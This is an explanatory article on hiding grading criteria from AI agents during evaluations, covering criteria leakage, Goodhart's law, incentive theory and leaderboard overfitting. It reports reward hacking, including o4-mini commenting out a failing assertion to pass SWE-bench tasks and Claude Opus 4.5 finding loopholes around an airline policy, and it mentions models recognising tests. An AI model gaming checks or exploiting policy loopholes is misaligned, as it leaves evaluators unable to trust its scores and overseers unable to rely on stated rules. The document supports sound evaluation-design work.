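# Hiding the grading criteria from AI agents under test: how it prevents gaming, how criteria leak, and where it fails

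## What it means to hide the grading criteria from an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies, governments and researchers measure agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. In many of these evaluations, the evaluator hides the scoring rules from the agent, because an agent that can see them can aim for a high score and neglect the task itself.

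Unlike a student taking an exam, an agent has no syllabus. It has only the task statement and whatever it can find in its environment, so an evaluator who hides too much of that information will fail good work.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* provides useful terms for describing these tests. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria. The agent works in an environment, usually an isolated computer system with the files and programs it needs, and sometimes a simulated customer. Evaluators run several attempts at each task (called "trials" in the guide) because a model's performance varies between runs. The transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. When the agent stops, a grader checks the work against the success criteria and produces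 a score.

The grader can check the transcript or the state the agent leaves behind, and the two may not match. For example, a booking agent can end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

A grader may be a program, a model or a person. For coding tasks it is usually a set of tests, small programs that run the submitted code and compare the result with the correct one. Visible tests are those the agent can read or run while it works. Hidden tests, also called held-out tests, run after the agent has finished, and the agent never sees them. Where no program can judge the work, such as whether a support agent was tactful, a model or a person checks it against each item in a rubric, a written list of criteria. Graders can have bugs too, so careful designers test them. A known good solution has to pass, and mutants, which are deliberately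 broken solutions, have to fail. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a set of 72 tasks in which agents program the rules of video games, makes each mutant by removing exactly one required ability from a working solution.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a test of coding agents that work unattended, hides its tests in a typical way. The agent works in one container (an isolated computing environment), and the grader runs in another and receives only the code history the agent has committed. For each of 20 requests, the agent gets a specification, the code so far and a tool for submitting. It moves on to the next request without learning whether it passed, or that the requests form a series. This is partly to prevent cheating, but also to match real use, where a developer who leaves an agent to work alone doesn't tell it whether its work is correct, and to test whether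 the agent can tell for itself.

### Four things an evaluator can withhold

"Hiding the criteria" can mean that an evaluator withholds what they want from the agent, how the grader will score its work, the expected answers, or the fact that a test is under way.

Evaluators usually tell the agent what they want, but some deliberately withhold part of it. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes "hidden intents", which are preferences, constraints and conventions that the simulated user has not mentioned but a good assistant would infer or ask about. These are separate from the benchmark's checklists, which define how the finished work is scored, such as whether a required file exists in the right format. An agent that waits for the user to spell everything out can satisfy the whole checklist and still do badly on the hidden intents.

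Scoring rules and expected answers are often stored together. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), which tests whether misleading charts fool agents that use web pages, every task file has a visible block with the page title, the instruction and the available actions. A hidden block holds the correct value, the correct action and the wrong actions that the chart is meant to induce. Scoring rules and answers are still worth distinguishing, because an agent can get one without the other. Contamination, in which an agent has seen test problems or solutions in its training data or looks them up during the run, reveals answers even when the scoring rules stay secret. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, guards against contamination by testing volunteered models on unreleased data in a closed environment.

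*Relic* (2026) states that an evaluator can fairly hide test cases but not requirements: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." If the public specification requires a program to handle all valid JSON files (a common data format), a valid JSON file the agent has never seen is a fair hidden test. If the specification requires JSON and CSV but the grader also tests YAML, a third format, the evaluator has added a hidden requirement. The same is true when a task requires an error log but the grader accepts only one exact, unpublished wording.

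The existence of the test is the hardest of the four to keep secret. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that the most capable models can often recognise an evaluation, and they built a tool to measure how often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked too often that it was in a test. Recognising a test need not change what a model does, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. A model can also know that it is in a test without knowing the grading criteria.

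### Goodhart's law and gaming

The usual argument for hiding success criteria rests on Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law has several variants, which work by different mechanisms, but the basic version implies that an agent that aims at its score may raise it without doing better work.

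Gaming means raising the score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. When an AI system does this, researchers call it reward hacking. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes a clear case from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source software. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models.) An assertion, a line of code that halts the program when something is wrong, was failing because some keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini instead commented out the assertion, submitted that as the fix, and passed. CAISI found that o4-mini passed in similar ways on 5 of 498 tasks.

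Hiding a test helps only to the extent that the agent cannot guess what it checks. This benchmark scores agents with hidden tests, but they did not prevent the agent from silencing the failing assertion. They probably could not have, since the bug report described the assertion and silencing it is an obvious way to make the failure go away.

In NIST's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say that a model games an evaluation, or cheats, when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, so that the result is no longer valid. This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as taking a shortcut through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. It doesn't require deceptive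 intent either. The NIST definition is more useful for judging a score, because a shortcut that no rule mentioned makes the result just as invalid as a forbidden one does.

### The flight that Claude Opus 4.5 should not have changed

Scores can also be wrong in the other direction. In one section of τ2-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, the agent plays an airline customer service worker and must follow the airline's written policy, which forbids changes to basic economy bookings. When a simulated customer asked for such a change, the correct response under the grading rubric was to refuse.

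The policy let passengers change flights only if they were in the higher cabins, but it let any passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy. To get around the restriction, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flight. In other attempts, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The grader scored these attempts as failures.

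Anthropic has described the episode in more than one way. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement, called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and attributed the failing mark to a solution the benchmark had not anticipated, while conceding that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The company's later guide called it a better solution for the user. The model's system card, the technical document published with it, was more critical, saying that the behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy and showed a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit. The outcome was better for the passenger, but an airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that they stay fixed might object to it.

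The policy's wording left open whether the agent could change a flight indirectly, but the rubric prohibited every route to a change. In effect, the grader enforced a rule the agent had never received. To check this, Anthropic rewrote the policy to state that it barred any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. So the failing marks are weak evidence of whether the model would obey a clear rule.

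The loopholes also distorted a comparison between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other setup and grading faults, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the loopholes. But the original tasks had hidden a gap of about ten points, and Anthropic advised against using the airline section to compare models.

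### One task statement, written several ways

A small coding task from *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) helps define the remaining terms. The task is to add a function to Ansible, a program for administering many computers at once. The function picks a suitable locale (the setting for language and character encoding) so that Ansible can read the output of other programs.

Suppose the task statement contains only that request. An agent writes a good function and names it `pick_locale`, but the hidden tests fail because they look for `get_best_parsable_locale`. This is under-specification, meaning that the statement omits something the grader requires and the agent cannot reasonably infer. Adding the function's name, file and arguments to the statement fixes the problem, and reveals roughly what a colleague could learn from the first line of the code.

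A fuller hint for the same task is thirteen times as long. It gives the shell command to run, the locales to prefer and the exception to raise on failure. A language model with access to the reference solution wrote this kind of description. Adding the hint over-specifies the task, because it tells the agent part of what the test is meant to make it work out.

Criteria leakage is information that lets the agent predict the grader's checks more accurately than the task requires. Suppose the task statement mentioned that the grader will try the function on a machine without the locale command. The agent could then handle that one case and ignore every other kind of unusual machine. Most leaks are less obvious. Che and colleagues once found a setting, in files that agents could read, whose name meant "the door closes". Only the grader used that setting, but its name was enough to reveal the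 idea. Answers can leak through the same channels. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) instructs a model that reviews transcripts to look for leaked answers in the prompt, tool definitions and earlier tool results. The model scores what it finds from 0 to 3, where 3 means the agent accessed the true answer and passed because of it.

Implicit guidance is anything in the prompt or environment that steers the agent towards good work without revealing how the grader scores it. An example is "Ansible runs on many kinds of system, so take care with unusual ones". This hint would be harmless with most graders, but it would come close to leaking the criteria if every hidden test concerned an unusual system.

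Whether an instruction leaks the grading criteria therefore depends on its context. Suppose the task statement tells the agent to prefer the locale C.utf8 and then en_US.utf8. If the hidden tests require that order and nothing in Ansible's code or documentation points to it, the instruction is a fair requirement, and without it the agent would have to guess. If the documentation already explains the order, and the evaluator wants to know whether the agent will read the documentation, the same instruction gives away the answer. For such cases, Che and colleagues use a rule of thumb that separates facts about the task from advice on how to pass. The task statement must disclose that the game builds its arena afresh on every run, but it may not tell the agent to write general code.

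### Between guessing and compliance

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, give a compact way to write the problem down. Let B(P) be the behaviours that the task statement requires, whether it states them outright or they follow from it together with the project's documentation. Let B(T) be the behaviours that the tests check, and B(G) those of the reference solution. In a well-formed task each set lies inside the next:

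B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The tests check part of what the statement requires, and the reference solution meets every requirement but also includes some of its author's arbitrary choices.

Gaming is possible when the statement requires behaviours that no test checks, which are those in B(P) but not in B(T). An agent that can see the tests can stop at B(T). Hiding the tests is supposed to prevent this by making the agent aim at the whole of B(P).

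The opposite problem arises when the tests check something outside B(P), such as a function name that the reference author happened to choose. The score then partly measures guessing, and it may also reward an agent for having memorised the reference solution. Anthropic's guide describes a related case from METR, an organisation that evaluates leading models. Some METR tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

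An evaluator can repair such a task by adding to the statement until B(P) covers everything the tests check, but B(P) has no exact boundary. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a program had to accept a destination written as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv` and write its output to that file. The statement did not make clear whether the program also had to handle file names that contain a colon. The reference solution handled them, but many agents' solutions did not. Yao and colleagues count this as a defect of the prompt and propose a sentence to settle it. If an evaluator adds enough such sentences, the agent has few decisions left to make, and the task becomes a test of compliance with the grader. The solve rate is a poor way to detect this, because it can rise both when a hint removes guesswork and when a hint gives away the solution.

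## What theory says about hidden criteria

### Ten qualities and four checks

Suppose a piece of work can have ten equally valuable qualities, and the grader checks four of them. The agent has enough effort to achieve only four. The score is the share of the four checked qualities that the work has, and true quality is the share of all ten.

An agent that knows the list supplies those four and scores 100%, although the true quality of its work is 40%. An agent that knows nothing about the list picks four at random. Each pick has a 40% chance of being on the list, so the agent's expected score is 40%, which matches the true quality. If a hint in the task statement narrows the candidates to five, the agent picks four of them and can expect 3.2 to count, which raises its expected score to 80% while the true quality stays at 40%.

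We can measure the size of a leak in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. There are 210 ways to choose four qualities from ten, so identifying the full list takes log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits. After the hint, five possible lists remain, and identifying the right one takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The hint has therefore leaked 5.4 bits, or 70% of the secret.

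| What the agent knows | Possible lists left | Bits leaked | Expected score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 210 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Five candidates | 5 | 5.4 | 80% | 40% |
| The exact list | 1 | 7.7 | 100% | 40% |

In this example, hiding the list makes the score more accurate but does not improve the work, because the agent supplies four qualities whether or not it knows the list. Hiding the list would improve the work only if it changed how much effort the agent makes or how it divides that effort.

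The accuracy also holds only on average. On a single task, the agent that knows nothing scores zero about 7% of the time and at least 75% about 12% of the time, so the evaluator needs many tasks. And real agents don't guess at random. If the grader checks the four most conventional qualities and the agent supplies them out of habit, the agent will score 100% without any leak.

### Paying for what can be measured

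Economists study a similar problem, in which a principal (such as an employer) wants work from an agent but can pay only for the parts it can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of jobs with several parts. In its model, the agent divides its effort among tasks at a personal cost C, and the principal receives a benefit B. The principal sees only noisy measures of the effort and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance on each task. The agent works on a task until a little more effort would raise C by as much as it raises the agent's pay. If the tasks compete for the same time, a higher rate on one draws effort away from the others.

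Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test results. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The best rate of pay for basic skills is

(B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂)

divided by a factor that grows with the teacher's dislike of risk and the noise in the test. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of teaching higher-order thinking climbs. So the more the two kinds of teaching compete, the less the school should pay for test results. The best rate can even be negative.

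In a starker case, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus only on punctuality, so a flat fee is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus and will divide it as they are asked to.

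Everyone in this model knows what the principal measures, and the remedy for gaming is a weaker incentive. But the model also implies that hiding which four of ten qualities the grader checks gives the agent a reason to supply the other six only if the grader might have checked them. An agent that knows no grader can check for tact can neglect it, however well the evaluator guards the list.

### When secrecy produces more work, and when it produces less

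Using secrecy to spread effort is an old idea, which *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces to Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood made a similar case in 2004 about English hospitals, which were gaming a published list of performance indicators. They wanted the assessment to be more random, and compared it to an unseen exam.

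Whether hiding the criteria works depends on how burdensome the effort is. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams to police patrols that deter speeding. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down only there. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers weigh the chance of a fine on every stretch of road and either slow down everywhere or ignore the police.

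The same logic applies to the ten qualities. Suppose the agent can now supply as many as it likes and earns one point for each checked quality it supplies, but each quality takes some effort, also measured in points. With a published list, it supplies the four listed qualities as long as each takes less than one point of effort. With a secret list, every quality has an expected return of 0.4 points. If each takes 0.3 points of effort, the agent supplies all ten, and secrecy raises true quality from 40% to 100%. If each takes 0.5, the agent supplies none, and true quality falls to zero. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements of a test to students who find learning difficult.

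Ederer and colleagues add a complication, which is that the agent knows something the principal doesn't. Their agent does two tasks and finds one of them easier, but the principal cannot tell which. One type of agent has the cost ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where e₁ and e₂ are its efforts on the two tasks and λ is how many times more costly it finds the second. The other type has the reverse preference. The principal wants both tasks done, and its benefit is

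(δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort) / (δ + 1)

so a high δ means that it cares a great deal about the neglected task.

If the principal publishes fixed rates of pay, the agent usually does only the task it finds easier. The principal can't fix this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know which task the agent finds harder. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help either, because a contract meant for one type of agent is even more attractive to the other. Ederer and colleagues proved that no menu of published linear contracts (those that pay a constant rate per unit of performance) gets both types to work on both tasks.

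Their alternative is a coin toss. The agent knows that one task will pay the rate β and the other only kβ, where k is less than 1, but it learns which is which after doing the work. An agent that neglects one task now runs the risk that it was the well-paid one. If it dislikes risk, it protects itself by evening out its efforts. As long as it works on both tasks, the gap between the two efforts is

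ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where r is the agent's aversion to risk. Doubling r halves the gap. An agent with little aversion to risk drops its harder task completely, since it cares about average pay and the coin toss leaves the average return on the two tasks equal.

The principal has to pay the agent extra to accept the gamble of the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues found that a published contract is better if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent isn't averse enough to risk, or if the principal's desire for balance is weaker than the agent's preference between the tasks. Secrecy has the clearest advantage when the agent's preference is slight, or when the agent is very averse to risk and the measurements are accurate. It is also better when the errors in the two measurements are tiny or almost identical. In these limiting cases, provided the principal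 values balance enough, the coin toss does about as well as if the principal had known the agent's preference.

They also considered jobs with many tasks, where the principal pays for a random few. Paying for fewer tasks pushes the agent harder towards balanced effort but exposes it to more risk. A principal that cares a lot about balance should therefore check fewer tasks, as long as the agent cannot predict which ones.

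These results assume linear pay. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated published contract could reproduce the incentives of any coin toss more cheaply, but they exclude such contracts as too hard to describe and understand. That objection is weaker when the grader is a program, and coding benchmarks often use a nonlinear rule anyway, in which the agent passes only if every test passes.

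All-or-nothing scoring changes the incentives in the ten-qualities example. With a secret list of four, an agent that supplies five qualities passes 2% of the time. With eight it passes 33% of the time, with nine 60%, and with all ten 100%. Supplying the tenth quality raises the chance of passing by 40 percentage points, compared with less than two for the fifth. Even an agent that is indifferent to risk therefore has a strong reason to supply all ten, if it can. But an agent that can manage only five gains almost nothing from honest work, and has more reason than before to look for another way to pass.

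### The cost of hiding a rule

Secrecy can also make the grader less accurate, a problem studied in work on strategic classification, where people change their details to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. Much of this work assumes they know the algorithm's rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when a bank hides its rule for approving loans and applicants try to work it out from the results of people they know.

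Suppose the pass mark is 70 and applicants can easily raise their scores by up to ten points. The bank has set the mark high enough that the right people pass after everyone has adjusted. Now it hides the mark, and applicants come to believe it is 69. Those between 60 and 69 raise their scores to 69 and fail. Those already between 69 and 70 see no need to adjust, and they fail too. All of them would have passed under a published rule, so a one-point mistake has affected a ten-point band. If applicants had guessed 71 instead, only those between 60 and 61 would have lost out, because they would have thought the mark was out of reach.

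Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting change in the error rate the "price of opacity". Let e be the published rule's error rate and E the share of applicants whose result changes because the rule is hidden. These changes can correct errors for at most a share e of applicants, so they create new errors for at least E − e. The price of opacity is therefore at least E − 2e, and secrecy always raises the error rate when E is more than twice e.

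They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, with simulated applicants who adjusted their details. When the applicants had few examples to learn from, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, it still lowered accuracy by about four. When examples were scarce, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the applicants it would have correctly approved if it had been published. In one of their illustrations, an applicant would have got the loan if she had left her details alone, but she guessed the rule wrongly, adjusted her details to fit her guess, and was rejected.

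The result depends on the bank expecting applicants to know a rule that it has hidden. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank that can predict the applicants' guesses can allow for them, and that the price of opacity is sometimes negative. The case against secrecy is therefore weaker than it appears from the loan figures, but the result does count against designing a grader for informed agents and then withholding the information. The METR tasks whose actual pass mark was higher than the stated one had this fault. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies the same question for rules that the decision-maker can revise as cases come in.

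### Which assumptions fit an AI agent

The agents in the economic models dislike work and want money. An AI agent isn't paid, and in a one-off evaluation it usually gets its score after it has finished. If it tailors its work to the grader, it probably learned to do so in training, where developers use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever behaviour scored well on earlier tasks. So only the developer, not the evaluator, can apply Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of weakening the incentive.

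Other assumptions fit AI agents better. An agent has limited time, steps and text, so effort on one part of a task can leave less for another. The evaluator rarely knows which parts a model finds easy. Evaluators usually want balanced work, since an online shop that handles everything except payment is of little use.

Risk aversion is the doubtful assumption. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which gives a model no reason to prefer a guaranteed 40% to a gamble with the same average. If models behave this way, Ederer and colleagues' coin toss will not lead them to balance their efforts. Secrecy could still work through Lazear's comparison of effort and expected returns, or through all-or-nothing scoring, but both work better with capable agents. The theory implies that testers should reveal more of the criteria to an agent that finds the task hard.

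The assumption that agents learn a hidden rule from examples fits language models fairly well, because their training data contains many published tests and rubrics. In the paper that established the standard model of strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues warned that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem" (quoted by Ghalme and colleagues), because outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions.

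### How reported scores leak a hidden test

Scores are decisions of this kind. An evaluator who keeps every test item secret can still reveal the test by reporting results, whatever the agent's motives are.

Suppose 100 entries, all with a true accuracy of 50%, take a hidden test of 500 yes-or-no items. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points (√(0.25/500)). The best of 100 independent draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner is expected to score about 55.6%, which is 5.6 points too high, even though nobody has cheated or seen an item. A developer who tries 100 versions of an agent on a hidden benchmark and reports the best one inflates the score in the same way.

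The distortion grows when entrants learn from their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions that use hidden answers to rank entrants on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. The kept submissions match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. On the 500-item test, 100 random submissions would reach about 60% without any knowledge of the subject. On fresh items, the same method would score 50%.

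In general, this attack inflates the score by an amount that grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. Honestly picking the best of k fixed entries inflates it by only about √((log k)/n). Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limited how often entrants could submit and based the final ranking on a separate private set. This protected the final ranking but not the public leaderboard.

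### Releasing less information

One solution is to give entrants less feedback. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the best so far is 62% and the margin is two points. An entry that scores 63.5% or 40% gets "62%". An entry that scores 64.6% gets "64%", because the Ladder rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin.

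This works because there can't be many improvements. With a margin of η, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score can go up only about 1/η times. The whole exchange between entrant and leaderboard then has a short description (which submissions improved, and to what score), so the entrant cannot learn much about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of

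(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

even if the entrant adapts every submission to the earlier results. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n).

The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the expression is 0.28, which would allow an error of 28 points, ignoring an unspecified constant. Its strength is that the expression barely grows with more submissions. At 10,000 submissions it is 0.31, while √(k/n) has passed 1.

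Blum and Hardt provide better evidence for practical use in experiments with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. They ran the majority-vote attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. Kaggle's method of reporting every score gave badly biased results, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true ones. Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. Entrants had overfitted little in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition, but doesn't test whether it prevents overfitting.

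Entrants can get round the Ladder by opening more accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. A test with ten accounts therefore needs about ten times as many items as a test with one.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses a more general version of the problem. An analyst can explore a training set freely but can check results against a hidden holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares the averages on the two sets. If they are close, it only confirms that they are, which reveals a single bit. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, and the algorithm returns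 the holdout average with carefully chosen random noise added.

The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in n, the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times it overfits grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this as a real restriction and proposes a method that covers a wider class of hypotheses. But Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² questions from a determined adversary who knows where the data came from. Blum and Hardt avoided this limit by requiring a leaderboard to be right only about the best entry so far.

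Dwork and colleagues also show that if the analyst has received b bits about the hidden data, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^b times what it would have been with no leak. On the 500-item test, the chance that a fixed entry's score is wrong by more than ten points is below 0.01%. A leak of 5.4 bits can multiply this by up to 42, to about 0.4%. After 20 bits the multiplier is about a million, which puts the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

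A leak of 5.4 bits also doubled the expected score in the ten-qualities example. The effect was that large because the list held only 7.7 bits. An evaluator with hundreds of independent items can tolerate a much larger leak than one whose grader checks four things.

The Ladder and Thresholdout protect only against overfitting to the particular items in a test. If the grader never checks whether a program deletes its temporary files, a fresh set of 500 items will have the same gap. An agent that exploits the gap will score too high on the new items as well, and neither method will detect it.

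### Which kinds of Goodhart's law secrecy can address

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018, and secrecy helps with some of them much more than others.

The regressional variant occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but not as good as their height suggests. The winner among 100 equal entries is a pure case, because its lead is entirely luck. Hiding the criteria cannot prevent this, because it happens even when nobody is trying to game the test. The evaluator can correct for it by discounting the top score or by retesting the winner on new items.

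In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. When people write programs in the usual way, the ones that pass more tests are generally better. But if a search process generates millions of programs and filters them by their test results, the top scorers may be very strange. Hiding the tests from the agent makes such a search harder, but a developer who keeps selecting on the hidden score can still carry it out. *Embedded Agency* says this variant is hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

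In the causal variant, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, intervening on one may therefore fail to affect the other. For instance, careful programmers tend to write long documentation, so a grader might reward length. An agent that knows this can write more documentation without being any more careful. Hiding the criterion helps only until the agent guesses it, and length is easy to guess.

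In the adversarial variant, the agent deliberately games the measure. This is usually what evaluators want to prevent when they hide their criteria. Secrecy can remove the information the agent needs, but it doesn't stop tricks that don't require that information, such as o4-mini's silencing of the failing assertion.

The damage done by the remaining gaps depends on how likely very large gaps are, as well as on the average size. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the discrepancy between a measure and the true goal as an optimiser pushes the measure higher. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the form depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, and that long tails, which make very large gaps more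 likely, favour the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that does not assume independence.

In a grader, a very large gap between score and quality is an exploit that earns full marks for worthless work. It can matter more than many small inaccuracies, because strong optimisation will tend to find it. Secrecy may delay that, but the evaluator still has to find and fix the exploit. This is a reason to test graders against mutants (deliberately broken solutions) even when the tests are hidden.

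## Where benchmark designers draw the line between task and criteria

Designers of a benchmark with hidden tests have to decide, sentence by sentence, what the agent under test may read. Che and colleagues wrote down their rules for this in instructions to the AI agents that did much of the work of building GameLogicBench. The paper reproduces those instructions, including the kinds of phrases that had to stay out of the task statements.

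### Three layers of information

In one of the simplest GameLogicBench tasks, the agent programs an enemy that must cross an arena without touching its walls. The agent can run a preview, which plays a single example arena and prints whether the enemy arrived, hit a wall or ran out of time. When the agent finishes, the grader runs the agent's code in several other scenarios and checks the game's rules at every tick (one update of the simulation).

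Che and colleagues sort every fact about a task into three layers. The task statement must disclose the game's requirements and fixed rules, such as the changing layout of the arena, but not how hard the scored scenarios are or whether anything changes partway through a run. Nothing the agent can read may mention the grading.

Much of the difficulty comes from the secret scenarios. Suppose a door closes halfway through a scored run. An enemy that planned its route only at the start will walk into the door, even though its code worked in the preview. An enemy that checks its surroundings at every step will find another way, even if its programmer didn't know about the door. Mentioning closing doors in the task statement would give this design away.

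The designers have two reasons for disclosing that arenas vary. Without this disclosure, the score would partly measure whether the agent happened to read the right project file. It would also be unfair to penalize an agent for writing code only for the example arena, since the task would not have called for more.

They also set conditions for a fair secret scenario. It must give the agent's code the same kinds of information as the preview does. It can make the situation harder, for example by narrowing a corridor, but it can't add a new requirement. Every mistake the grader penalizes must break a rule in the task statement or the project's files. Every rule in the statement must also come up in at least one scenario, so that none is a decoy.

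Some tasks can't be both fair and hard. One example is writing a function that maps each input to one correct output and keeps no state. To be fair, the designers must state the rules the function follows, but those rules determine the right output for every input, so the agent only has to transcribe them into code. Hidden tests will still catch an agent that memorised the examples, but they don't make the task harder. Che and colleagues tried to fix tasks whose answers followed directly from the statement by deleting hints and withdrawing example tests. Neither change helped, and they no longer build tasks around such functions.

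For tasks set in real open-source projects, the designers leave out of the task statement any rule that the agent can find in the code, since reading the code is part of the test. To check that this is fair, they list every fact the grader relies on and look for a place where the agent could learn it. If there is none, they must state the fact plainly in the task statement. In a task on character movement, for example, the agent reads that a character who leaves the ground does not start to fall for 0.1 seconds, which seems to be a fact it could not learn elsewhere.

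### When a requirement is also a hint

Che and colleagues' rule of thumb about facts and advice allows the task statement to require code that works in any arena the game generates, because a real work order would include that requirement. They ban phrases such as "don't hardcode" and "requery every frame instead of caching" because they think these give away the answer.

The distinction is slight for "don't hardcode". A program with one arena's route written into it would violate the requirement, so an agent that understands the requirement already knows not to hardcode, and the advice adds hardly any information. "Requery every frame" adds more, because the agent can infer from it that something may change during a run, which it couldn't learn from the requirement.

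The distinction between facts and advice also doesn't match what the designers withhold. Telling the agent that a door can close would give it a fact about the game, but would leak more than the advice "don't hardcode" would. A better test is whether a sentence helps the agent predict the secret scenarios.

The designers did not always follow their own rule. They tell reviewers to remove any words that refer to other situations used in the evaluation, but the published statement for the character-movement task mentions "evaluation worlds" and adds that the input script, meaning which keys the player holds and when, varies from run to run. Elsewhere, the designers list unusual but legal patterns of calls among the difficulties that the agent should not be told about. The statement also requires the character to climb steps whichever way it is travelling. This is a fair requirement, but it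 also hints at a scored scenario in which the character approaches a step from the opposite side to the one shown in the preview.

Such hints have not made the tasks easy. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 43% of the tasks set in existing projects, compared with 62% of the simplest tasks. But Che and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with and without the banned wording, so the ban's effect is unknown.

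They also bar the task statement from telling the agent to "iterate until the preview passes". This ban is easier to defend, because the instruction would define finished work as passing a check of one scenario.

### What the hidden scenarios catch

Before admitting a task, the designers run its grader on several solutions of their own. These include the mutants and a correct solution that must pass by a clear margin. The designers also use a second correct solution, written differently, to guard against a grader that accepts only one style. The grader must fail a naive solution containing mistakes that an experienced programmer might make without understanding the mechanic. Of roughly 200 task ideas, 122 got through construction and these checks, and human reviewers admitted 72.

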